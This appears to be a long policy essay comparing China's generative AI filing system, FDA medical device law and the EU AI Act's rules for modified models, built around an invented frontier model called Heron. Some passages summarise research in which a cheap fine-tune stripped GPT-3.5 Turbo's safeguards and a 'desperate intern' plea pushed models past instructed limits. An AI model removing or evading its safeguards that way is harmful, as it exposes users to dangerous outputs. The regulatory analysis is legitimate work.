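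Then the company gives officials test accounts so they can question the model themselves before the public does. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hands this work to outside agencies. This goes considerably further than the American registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues, which left testing to the developers. A company's self-assessment can be optimistic or careless, but it is harder for the company to fake a model's answers to questions it has not seen.

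### From 190 entries to 1,245

By August 2024, a year after the generative AI rules took effect, 190 models had completed the filing. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 applications registered, according to the latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of November 20, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered locally |
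|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for February come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The figures for the end of 2024 and for August 2026 come from subtracting the additions reported by MLex and the CAC.

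Local registration, the lighter route, is growing faster than filing. There were 48 new filings and 46 new registrations in January and February 2026, and 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October. The CAC's workload may be one reason. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for riskier models. Local registration has a similar effect, although it sorts products by whether they have their own model rather than by how risky they are.

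Of the 133 services filed in September and October, three run on mobile phones and one is an AI companion. The rules now cover products quite unlike the chatbots of 2023, but such products are still a small minority of entries. Very few of the 1,245 services can be running frontier models, and the published count doesn't distinguish them from the rest, so readers can learn almost nothing about frontier AI from the totals.

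The notice also lists one service that changed its filed information during those two months. That is a low number, given how often developers update their models. Under the standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but presumably few updates lead to a changed entry.

### Registration or license?

Bit Wise quotes two scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, writes that many AI firms are "merely required to register their security assessment filings with local offices" of the CAC and need no license before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators came to treat the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

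Four practical questions help here, since the word *beian* cannot settle this. May a service run before the authority accepts its filing? Can the authority withhold acceptance? Are the criteria public? Can a company appeal a refusal? The same questions would work equally well for the American export order on access to AI models.

On the first question, the legal text supports Zhang. The 2022 rules give companies 10 working days after launch to file, which would make no sense for a license. The 2018 rules require the assessment report before launch but do not tell the provider to wait for an answer. For generative AI, practice is much stricter than the text. Bit Wise concludes that officials get access to public products before release and can keep them offline. The deep synthesis rules let app stores reject unfiled products, and Zhong Lun reports that the major stores check for a filing before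 listing a product. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content, which suggests that small services do sometimes operate without a filing number.

Officials can withhold acceptance. For the large model filing, a company may have to fine-tune and resubmit its model several times before the CAC is satisfied with its behavior. The CAC is supposed to finish the routine algorithm filing within 30 working days of receiving complete documents, but Zhong Lun's lawyers have seen revisions extend it to more than two months. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how often models are held up. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the models came from research institutions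 that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

The criteria are only partly public. Any company can read the national standard and calculate whether its model scores above 90%. But officials keep the questions they ask through their test accounts secret, and a company that passes its own tests can still fail the official ones. The interviewees agreed that the tests concentrate on forbidden content, but said the procedure varied from month to month and from company to company.

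Companies seem to have no real way to appeal, because regulators don't refuse filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot exactly fail; it adjusts the model and tries again. This may be worse for the company than a rejection. China's Administrative Licensing Law requires an agency that turns down a license to give its reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision, but a filing that stays open produces no decision to challenge.

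Sheehan is right about the large model filing, which is a de facto license for any public service big enough to be noticed. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing and probably the local registration too, and those make up a growing share of what companies do to comply. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the local route is light only for applications that call a model the CAC has already accepted through the large model filing.

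The best evidence for this is now more than two years old, and Bit Wise notes that the sources sometimes contradicted each other, but later developments support it. The companion rules write part of the earlier practice into law by requiring app stores to verify that a companion service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. App stores can refuse or remove services that have not. For most companies, losing access to app stores would be a far greater penalty than the fines, which range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations and up to twice that if someone's life or health suffers.

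### What Heron's developer would have to tell the CAC

If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the first section, offered it to the public in China, the developer would make both filings, attach its keywords and test questions, and give officials an account, which they would use to try the model before release. Heron's training compute would make no difference, because no Chinese filing rule described here has a compute threshold. The Chinese system would therefore cover a model that the American proposals might miss.

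They would have heard nothing during the three months of internal use. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's generative AI rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. This is reasonable for a regulator of public opinion, since a model used only inside a company doesn't reach the public. But the exemption covers the months when the dangers of internal use that McKernon and colleagues acknowledged could arise.

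Ethics review measures issued in March 2026 partly fill this gap by covering companies' AI research as well as their products. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), ethics committees must register on a national platform and report every year. Three kinds of work need a further review by experts: human-machine systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health, models able to steer social attitudes, and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. A frontier model that a company uses to write its own code might fall under the third, but that is far from certain. A system can skip this expert review if it has already completed one of the older filings and that filing included an ethics review.

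Dangerous capabilities are the most serious omission. Of the 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025, eight concern violations of "socialist core values" (a category that includes terrorism and pornography), nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, seven individual rights, and two inaccurate or useless answers. None covers helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An examiner might count an answer that helped with either as a danger to national security or health, but a company could write all 2,000 test questions without asking about biological weapons or hacking.

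The pass mark is also too low to protect against weapons advice, where one usable answer could be enough. A company that samples 1,000 answers can pass with 100 bad ones. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, whose harm is spread over many conversations.

China's 2024 document addressed these dangers by telling providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, to be careful with systems that might deceive humans or copy themselves, and to watch for AI being used to help with malware or with chemical or biological weapons. It set no test for any of this, and the 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing the passage. The privacy association IAPP noted in July 2026 that China's earlier AI rules also gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents, which act on a user's behalf.

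A more hopeful view is that China has already done the politically difficult part, which is getting access to models before release. Adding a 32nd risk to the list is easy by comparison, and officials may already use their test accounts to ask about pathogens, though outsiders don't know. The obstacle would be expertise. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Officials skilled at spotting forbidden political content would need a lot of help to judge whether a protocol for growing a virus would work.

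The rules don't clearly cover publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. They apply to providing a service, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers one through an interface. DeepSeek, which helped to draft the standard, publishes the weights of its models. It also runs a public chatbot that the rules do cover, but someone who downloads the weights and strips out the safety training has no dealings with the CAC unless they open a service of their own. The standard does cover models that run on a user's device, which must carry their own keyword filters, keep safety logs and receive security updates whenever they connect to the network. A phone manufacturer can arrange this because it controls the software on the phone, but a developer has no such control over a copy of its weights on somebody else's computer.

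The tuned version of Heron would be a borderline case. The lighter registration is for applications that "directly" call a filed model, and the second firm has changed how the model behaves, though without holding its weights. If local officials decided it was still the filed Heron, registration alone would be enough. If they decided it was a new model, the firm would need the full filing and would have to describe training data that only Heron's developer has seen.

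Finally, the generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in China, but not services that Chinese companies offer only to users abroad. Foreign companies that serve people in China have to comply, and Yin and colleagues say the CAC reviews products that depend on foreign services more cautiously. The draft companion rules also left out products aimed at overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* A Chinese developer could therefore offer a frontier model to millions of people abroad without an entry in the registry, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for acceptance at home.

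## Intended use: medical device approval and general-purpose models

Chinese officials decide whether an AI service must file by asking whether the public can use it. The FDA starts instead with a product's intended use, meaning what its maker wants people to use it for. Intended use determines whether US medical device law applies and what evidence the maker must supply. This test suits products with one job, such as a thermometer. It is much harder to apply to a frontier model, which its developer offers for almost any task people can put into words.

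### How software becomes a medical device

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document, quotes the statute, which defines a device as an instrument, machine or "other similar or related article" intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. Products that work mainly by chemical action fall under drug law instead. Otherwise the definition depends on purpose, so two products with identical parts can have different legal status. This made sense when much of the danger lay in the seller's promises. For example, an electric belt that does nothing causes harm only when someone buys it in place of treatment.

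The maker's claims are the obvious evidence of a product's purpose, but the FDA may also consider other evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by the student researchers Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, lists the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution, and what the company knows about how customers use it. The FDA relied on such evidence in the cigarette case, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether it was enough to establish purpose.

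Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 by removing several kinds of software. One exemption covers software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that has nothing to do with disease. Another covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), decision support has to meet four conditions, which in simplified form are:

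1. It does not process medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical references.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions on January 6, 2026. It says it does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices. An app may claim that its breathing exercises help people live well with migraines, but an app that claims to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy. A wearable sensor may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading if it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The FDA also looks at what the product does, so a disclaimer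 would not protect an app that gives treatment advice.

The new decision support guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics thought stricter than the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote AI innovation. The effect on AI could still be considerable. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the researcher Bill Lotter identifies two radiology uses on which the FDA has reversed its 2022 position. For example, a language model that works from a radiologist's written report does not process an image, so the first condition need not exclude it. The exemption does not cover software for patients, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that existing device policies still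 apply to functions for patients or caregivers that meet the definition of a device.

### Why a scan reader needs clearance and a chatbot may not

| Product | What the maker offers it for | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads chest scans | Finding disease in an image | Device |
| Reference tool for doctors | Suggesting diagnoses, with reasons a doctor can check | Exempt |
| Symptom checker for patients | Telling users what illness they may have | Device |
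| Sleep tracker | Encouraging better sleep habits | Exempt |
| General chatbot | Answering questions of every kind | The FDA does not treat it as a device |

A company that sells software to read medical scans normally needs clearance from the FDA, which compares the device with one already on the market. A patient can upload the same scan to a general chatbot and ask what it shows. Decision support software is exempt only if it serves professionals, and a wellness product only if it doesn't diagnose, so neither exemption really fits the chatbot. The chatbot avoids regulation at an earlier step, because its developer says it has no medical purpose and the FDA has not challenged that claim.

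In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and get help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI's announcement said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile think it is legally a medical device anyway. The disclaimer has worked so far, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's oversight.

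### Two chatbots and a set of emergencies

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general-purpose model within the exemption from medical device regulation. The researchers told GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to act as decision support that the FDA had not authorized. The models could offer recommendations to a health professional but not specific diagnoses or treatment orders, especially in an emergency. The researchers then asked about preventive care, about an emergency, and about the same emergency with a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They repeated these requests five times in each of five medical settings, from cardiac arrest to opioid overdose, which gave 25 answers per model to each type of request. In a second round, the instructions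 included 48 examples copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency with intern's plea, short instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Emergency with intern's plea, 48 examples added | 68% | 76% |

The preventive care figures count only final answers, because Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like reply and then replaced it with a refusal. Adding the examples did not change the overall rates for plain emergencies. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but this seems inconsistent with their own table of selected recommendations, in which Llama-3 suggests aspirin for an opioid overdose.

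The study shows that a written instruction did not keep these two models within a legal category. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than the 2024 versions tested, or about stronger controls such as separate filters. The scoring counted telling someone to give naloxone for an opioid overdose as device-like, although bystanders learn to do this. A model with a perfect score would have withheld that advice, so the high rates of device-like output are evidence about whether the models stayed within the legal category more than about danger to patients.

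### More than 1,500 AI devices, and perhaps one language model

By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 86 in the second quarter of that year. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that none of the devices authorized so far used generative AI.

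The company UpDoc appears to contradict this. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced clearance of what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. The clearance seems to date from December 23, 2025, although Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautioned on the day of the announcement that UpDoc might have meant a newer one.

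UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing it, and patients report their blood sugar by voice or text. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The health department may therefore be counting only devices in which generative AI performs the medical task. It would then count no language-model devices, whereas UpDoc would count one, its own app. The conversation can still cause harm, because even a correct algorithm gives the wrong dose if the model records the wrong blood sugar.

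FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. It lists no clinical studies, only usability tests and software documentation. The FDA (2025) clearance letter classifies UpDoc as a "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", an old class for lung calculations that now includes software for drug doses. If someone found a dangerous fault in a model that American devices rely on, the FDA's public list would not show which devices to check, whereas the filing numbers on Chinese apps would show which apps to check. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices built on foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products use).

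### What the FDA's advisers could not settle

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives the agency outside advice, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI devices. In its briefing paper for the meeting, the FDA acknowledged "open questions" about how to regulate products that might fall within its authority. MedTech Dive reports that experts at the committee's November 2025 meeting on digital mental health worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told that meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

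These concerns were largely about products the FDA does not regulate, and neither meeting led to a policy on generative AI. In August 2026, 21 months after the first meeting, the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, says the paper does not address whether its ideas would require new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that the paper still leaves developers unable to tell which generative AI functions count as devices.

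In the meantime, some products are reaching patients through an FDA pilot program that lets companies collect data on their products without the usual authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

### The argument that intended use cannot define a general-purpose model

The case against intended use combines points from several critics, and it is easiest to assess as a series of premises:

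1. The FDA can regulate a product as a device only if its maker intends a medical use, and it judges the product's safety for that use.
2. Judging safety for a use requires knowing roughly who will use the product, what for, and what could go wrong.
3. The developer of a general-purpose model offers it for no use in particular. Its medical ability comes from broad training data, not from a decision to build a medical product.
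4. A disclaimer can remove the medical purpose without changing what the model can do or what people ask it.
5. Nobody can reliably confine a general-purpose model's answers to an approved use.

If all five are true, a general-purpose model is either not a device or a device with far more uses than anyone could test. A regulator would learn little about the model's dangers from either description.

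The first two premises are sound, and the second also applies outside American law. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a model's general capabilities also conflict with how European device law manages risk, even after a developer has tuned the model for a medical task. The third was more convincing before developers began selling health products under their own names. The fourth describes current practice accurately, but the law does not require the FDA to accept a disclaimer.

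The fifth premise is the weakest. Weissman and colleagues tested only written instructions, while UpDoc confined its language model by keeping it away from the dose calculation. But this confined only the product built around the model, which can presumably still discuss cancer treatment or tax law with anyone who uses it outside that product. The argument therefore works against intended use as a description of a model, but much less well against it as a way to sort products.

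### Regulating the use, the behavior or the model

The FDA's own approach is to regulate each use. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) explains that the agency would evaluate the final product users see according to its intended use and risk. This gives the FDA a definite claim to test and a company to hold responsible. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports scaling oversight to risk but wants the FDA to exclude tools that do not meet the statutory definition of a medical device.

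The problem with this approach is that it rewards companies for promising less. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. A company that builds a careful diabetes tool has to satisfy the FDA, but a company whose chatbot will discuss diabetes with anyone can avoid review by limiting its claims.

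Martin and Peile would instead infer the intended use from actual behavior. They argue that OpenAI knows its users ask medical questions, and that if ChatGPT Health lacks safeguards against being used for diagnosis, the omission is part of its design. The second point is weak, because makers leave out safeguards against many uses they do not intend. A kitchen knife, for example, has nothing to prevent its use in surgery. OpenAI's invitation to users to upload health records and discuss test results is much better evidence of a medical purpose.

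Even so, this approach probably works only for products aimed at health. If knowing that customers ask medical questions were enough to make a product a device, search engines might be devices too. A court would then have to decide where the FDA's authority ends, and since *Loper Bright* it would do so without deferring to the agency's interpretation. Winning could also create a problem for the FDA, because it would have to require evidence for a very wide range of medical conversations or tell the developer to stop them, though some surely help people who cannot easily see a doctor.

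The remaining possibility is to regulate the model itself. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA might authorize "generalized" decision support without tying it to a particular disease, or might assess the company instead of each product. They admit that nobody knows the best way to judge safety across such a broad range of uses. The question of whether any regulator should approve frontier models before release goes well beyond medicine.

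The August discussion paper takes a small step in this direction. Developers of foundation models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their products were safe and effective. The FDA would learn more about the models used in medical products, but only from developers who chose to take part.

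It is probably best to regulate each use as the FDA does now, and also to treat a chatbot as a device when its developer designs or promotes it for personal medical questions. That would cover the clearest cases without turning every general model into a medical product. It would leave most uses of frontier models to other laws, which seems right for a medical regulator.

### Heron under device law

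Heron's developer offers its model to the public as a general assistant. If its terms also say that nobody should use the model for medical advice, the developer would in practice file nothing with the FDA. Heron's training compute, its three months of internal use and the most dangerous things it might do would make no difference. No developer offers a model for making biological weapons or breaking into hospital networks, so a test based on the developer's purpose will never bring those abilities to a regulator's attention.

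By contrast, if the firm that fine-tuned Heron sold its version to patients as a way to interpret their symptoms, the product would be a device, and the firm would have to show that it was safe for that use. If the firm sold the same version to doctors, for use with written records and with reasons they could check, the product might be exempt. Either way, the firm never held Heron's weights, and its evidence would describe the model as it was when tested. The FDA has asked for comments on how device makers could detect and respond to changes in someone else's model, for example through contracts or technical controls.

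## When a changed model counts as a new product

Every registry needs a rule for when a modified product keeps its existing entry. A car, for example, keeps its identification number when the owner replaces the tires. If the rule is too strict, officials have to process too many filings about trivial changes, but if it is too loose, a product can change gradually until its entry no longer describes it. Setting this rule is harder for AI models because developers update them often and customers can alter them too.

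The FDA asks whether a changed medical device is still as safe as an older one. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, mostly asks how much computing power was used to make the change.

### Clearance by comparison

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale go through premarket notification, usually called the 510(k) route after a section of the statute. It dates from 1976, when Congress sorted devices into three classes according to how much control they need. A new type of device starts in the strictest class, which normally requires independent proof that it is safe and effective. The 510(k) route lets a maker avoid this by showing that its device resembles an older one. As FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains, it works like this:

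1. The maker chooses a predicate, meaning a device already lawfully on the market. The predicate may date from before May 28, 1976, or the FDA may have moved it to a lower class, or it may have come through the 510(k) route itself.
2. The maker files a comparison of the two devices at least 90 days before it plans to start selling.
3. The FDA checks that both have the same intended use. A different disease or group of patients does not always count as a new use.
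4. The FDA compares their materials, design, energy source and other features. If these are the same, the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate.
5. If the technology differs significantly, the maker must show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The differences also must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".
6. If the device passes, the FDA clears it and puts it in the predicate's class. If it fails for lack of data, the maker can file again with more.

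Legally this is a notification, but in practice it is a form of approval, because the maker cannot sell the device until the FDA issues an order clearing it. It is easier than full approval because the FDA relies partly on its earlier judgment that the predicate was safe. The statute also limits the FDA to requesting only the information it needs to compare the technologies.

A maker that changes its own device needs a new clearance through the same route if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The maker initially decides for itself whether a change meets either condition.

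### Chains of small differences

A cleared device can serve as the next device's predicate, so small differences can add up over many generations. Suppose that reviewers cannot detect a drop of one percentage point in the share of tumors that a scanner finds. If the first scanner finds 95% and each new model is one point worse than its predicate, the tenth successor finds only 85%, even though reviewers detected no drop in any single comparison.

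Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known case. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites them to show how missing the differences between successive devices can have "disastrous effects on patients". *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one of these hips, made by DePuy, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the DePuy hip without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

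Critics often cite *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011), which examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had judged could involve serious harm or death. In 80 of them (71%), the device had come through the 510(k) route, and in 21 (19%) through full approval. Because far more devices take the 510(k) route, the gap is weaker evidence against that route than it looks, but the figures do show that it lets through many devices that can seriously hurt people.

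In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues identified 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that were under the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could find the predicates of 127, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same class. In a comparison with matched controls, devices with a recalled predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a later serious recall. Some of that gap may exist because certain devices, such as ventilators, are more dangerous when they fail. Still, it is hard to see why a maker should be able to rely on the safety record of a device with a serious recall. In 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance proposing that makers prefer predicates without design-related recalls.

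Defenders of the 510(k) route argue that most new devices are modest improvements on old ones. If a catheter with a slightly better coating needed its own clinical trial, many makers would not bother, and patients would keep getting the old coating. The FDA says in its guidance that new devices are rarely identical to their predicates and that the agency applies the test flexibly to keep up with technology. The defenders' argument is good for catheters, because engineers usually understand what a new coating could do. It is less convincing for an artificial hip with a different bearing surface, whose faults may take years to appear.

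The argument is weaker still for frontier models, because no regulator has ever found the first model in a chain of predicates safe on independent evidence. A developer could name last year's model as the predicate for this year's, and the two might have a similar architecture and the same range of uses, but there would be no earlier safety finding to rely on. The most useful part of the test would be the ban on differences that raise new safety questions. The first model in a line that can break into a well-defended network raises such a question, however similar its design is to earlier models.

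### Updates approved in advance

This system is a particular problem for software makers, who may want to retrain a product every few months. Congress responded in 2022 by expressly allowing the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes before the maker makes them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models, explains that the maker needs no new marketing submission for planned changes that follow the plan's protocol and meet its acceptance criteria. FDA guidance recommends that the maker record, but not release, any change that fails the criteria.

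The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for reviewers to assess them
- a modification protocol, which covers the data for retraining, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates will reach users
- an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact

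For example, the maker of software that finds lung tumors on scans could plan to retrain the software on images from new scanner brands. The protocol might require the updated software to find at least 94% of the tumors in a sealed test set, with no more false alarms than before. Reviewers can judge that plan without seeing the future software, because they know what the software is for and what would count as a bad result.

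If a later device uses this software as its predicate, the statute also requires the FDA to compare that device with the version it originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. Without that rule, the chain of predicates could grow each time someone retrained the software.

An open-ended gain in ability is much harder to specify. Further training may improve a general-purpose model's programming, chemistry and persuasion together, including in ways that nobody planned. A plan can set pass marks only for abilities that someone thought to test. Under device plans, better performance is also mostly considered desirable, but for a frontier model, a better score in virology may be what officials are worried about. A plan for such a model would need maximum as well as minimum scores, with a new review if the model exceeded a maximum.

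Ceilings like these seem feasible for dangers that people already know how to test for. They would do little about an ability nobody expected, so a plan would also need a duty to stop and report unexpected results.

Retraining is also unpredictable. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* argues that claims about a regularly retrained system should describe its training recipe, because one trained copy's test results do not describe the next version. For the fine-tuning recipes in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing. Nobody could audit a frontier model's main training that way, because one run takes weeks or months on a huge cluster. A plan might therefore be realistic for small, repeated fine-tunes of a frontier model long before it is realistic for the next generation.

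### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and places it on the European market. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

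The rule still stands, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it, adding that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests on August 24. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission may revise them.

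The Commission chose a fraction because changing a large model takes more computing than making the same change to a small one. Its guidelines give a common approximation for the training compute of a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change P, so the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute equals the ratio of the two amounts of data. In effect, the rule's test is whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as its developer did. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 10 trillion.

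Very few companies modify a model with enough compute to cross the EU AI Act's threshold. The Commission acknowledges this and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also calls the thresholds relatively high. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold based on compute. A small firm that tunes a model to answer questions about train tickets should not have to document it as though it had built a new one, and compute is much easier to measure than danger. A firm that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and new data, unless the original model carries systemic risk, in which case the firm takes on the risk duties as well.

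A developer that changes its own model faces no such threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Heron's developer doubled the model's training compute after release, the result would probably still count as Heron. The developer would have to update its documentation and keep assessing systemic risk, so the change could still be noticed, but one name would cover versions with very different abilities.

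### A small fine-tune that removes the safeguards

Heron took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the one-third threshold is about 2.7 × 10²⁵. The firm that fine-tuned it used 10²⁴, which falls short by a factor of nearly 27. By this measure the firm is not a provider, even if its fine-tune removed Heron's safeguards.

Removing safeguards can take very little training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples. They did this through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. Developers have since had three years to screen for this, but screening cannot help once somebody has a copy of the weights. The amount of training data is a poor guide to this kind of change, because the model already contains the dangerous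 knowledge and the fine-tune only has to stop it from refusing.

The guidelines' one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, and the underlying test includes whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore argue that a firm that removed a model's safeguards had become a provider, however little compute it used. The Commission's FAQ would make that harder to argue, because it says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass one third.

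A footnote in the guidelines gives a better answer for Heron. The Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model, and the footnote gives tuning through an online interface as an example. The second firm never held Heron's weights. If the Commission concluded that Heron's developer had made the change through its tuning service, the tuned version would still be Heron and the developer would remain responsible for its risks. This seems right, since the developer can inspect the tuning data and switch the result off. If the developer had published the weights, it could do neither, and the gap would remain.

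If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, and the original carries systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, a firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify Heron would then be a provider if it could neither find out nor estimate Heron's training compute, but not if it knew the figure. Developers can therefore spare their customers some regulation by disclosing it.

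Small changes can add up here, as they do with predicates. If three firms in turn each added 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations to Heron, they would nearly double its training compute, but no single firm would cross the threshold. The guidelines do not specify how to treat such a series.

### Tools, prompts, copies and longer thinking

Some changes make a model much more capable with little or no further training. This is how the one-third rule handles five changes that another company might make to Heron:

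| Change | Extra training compute | Result under the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune that removes safeguards | 10²⁴ | No new provider |
| New tools, such as a web browser | None | No new provider |
| New system prompt | None | No new provider |
| More computation for each answer | None | No new provider |
| Distilled copy | Counted afresh, without Heron's own training | Probably a new model, but perhaps below the systemic-risk line |

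The FDA's test is better suited to most of these. If Heron were part of a cleared medical device, the maker would have to ask whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, regardless of how much computing it took. But that test works because a device has a defined use against which its safety can be judged, and Heron has no defined use.

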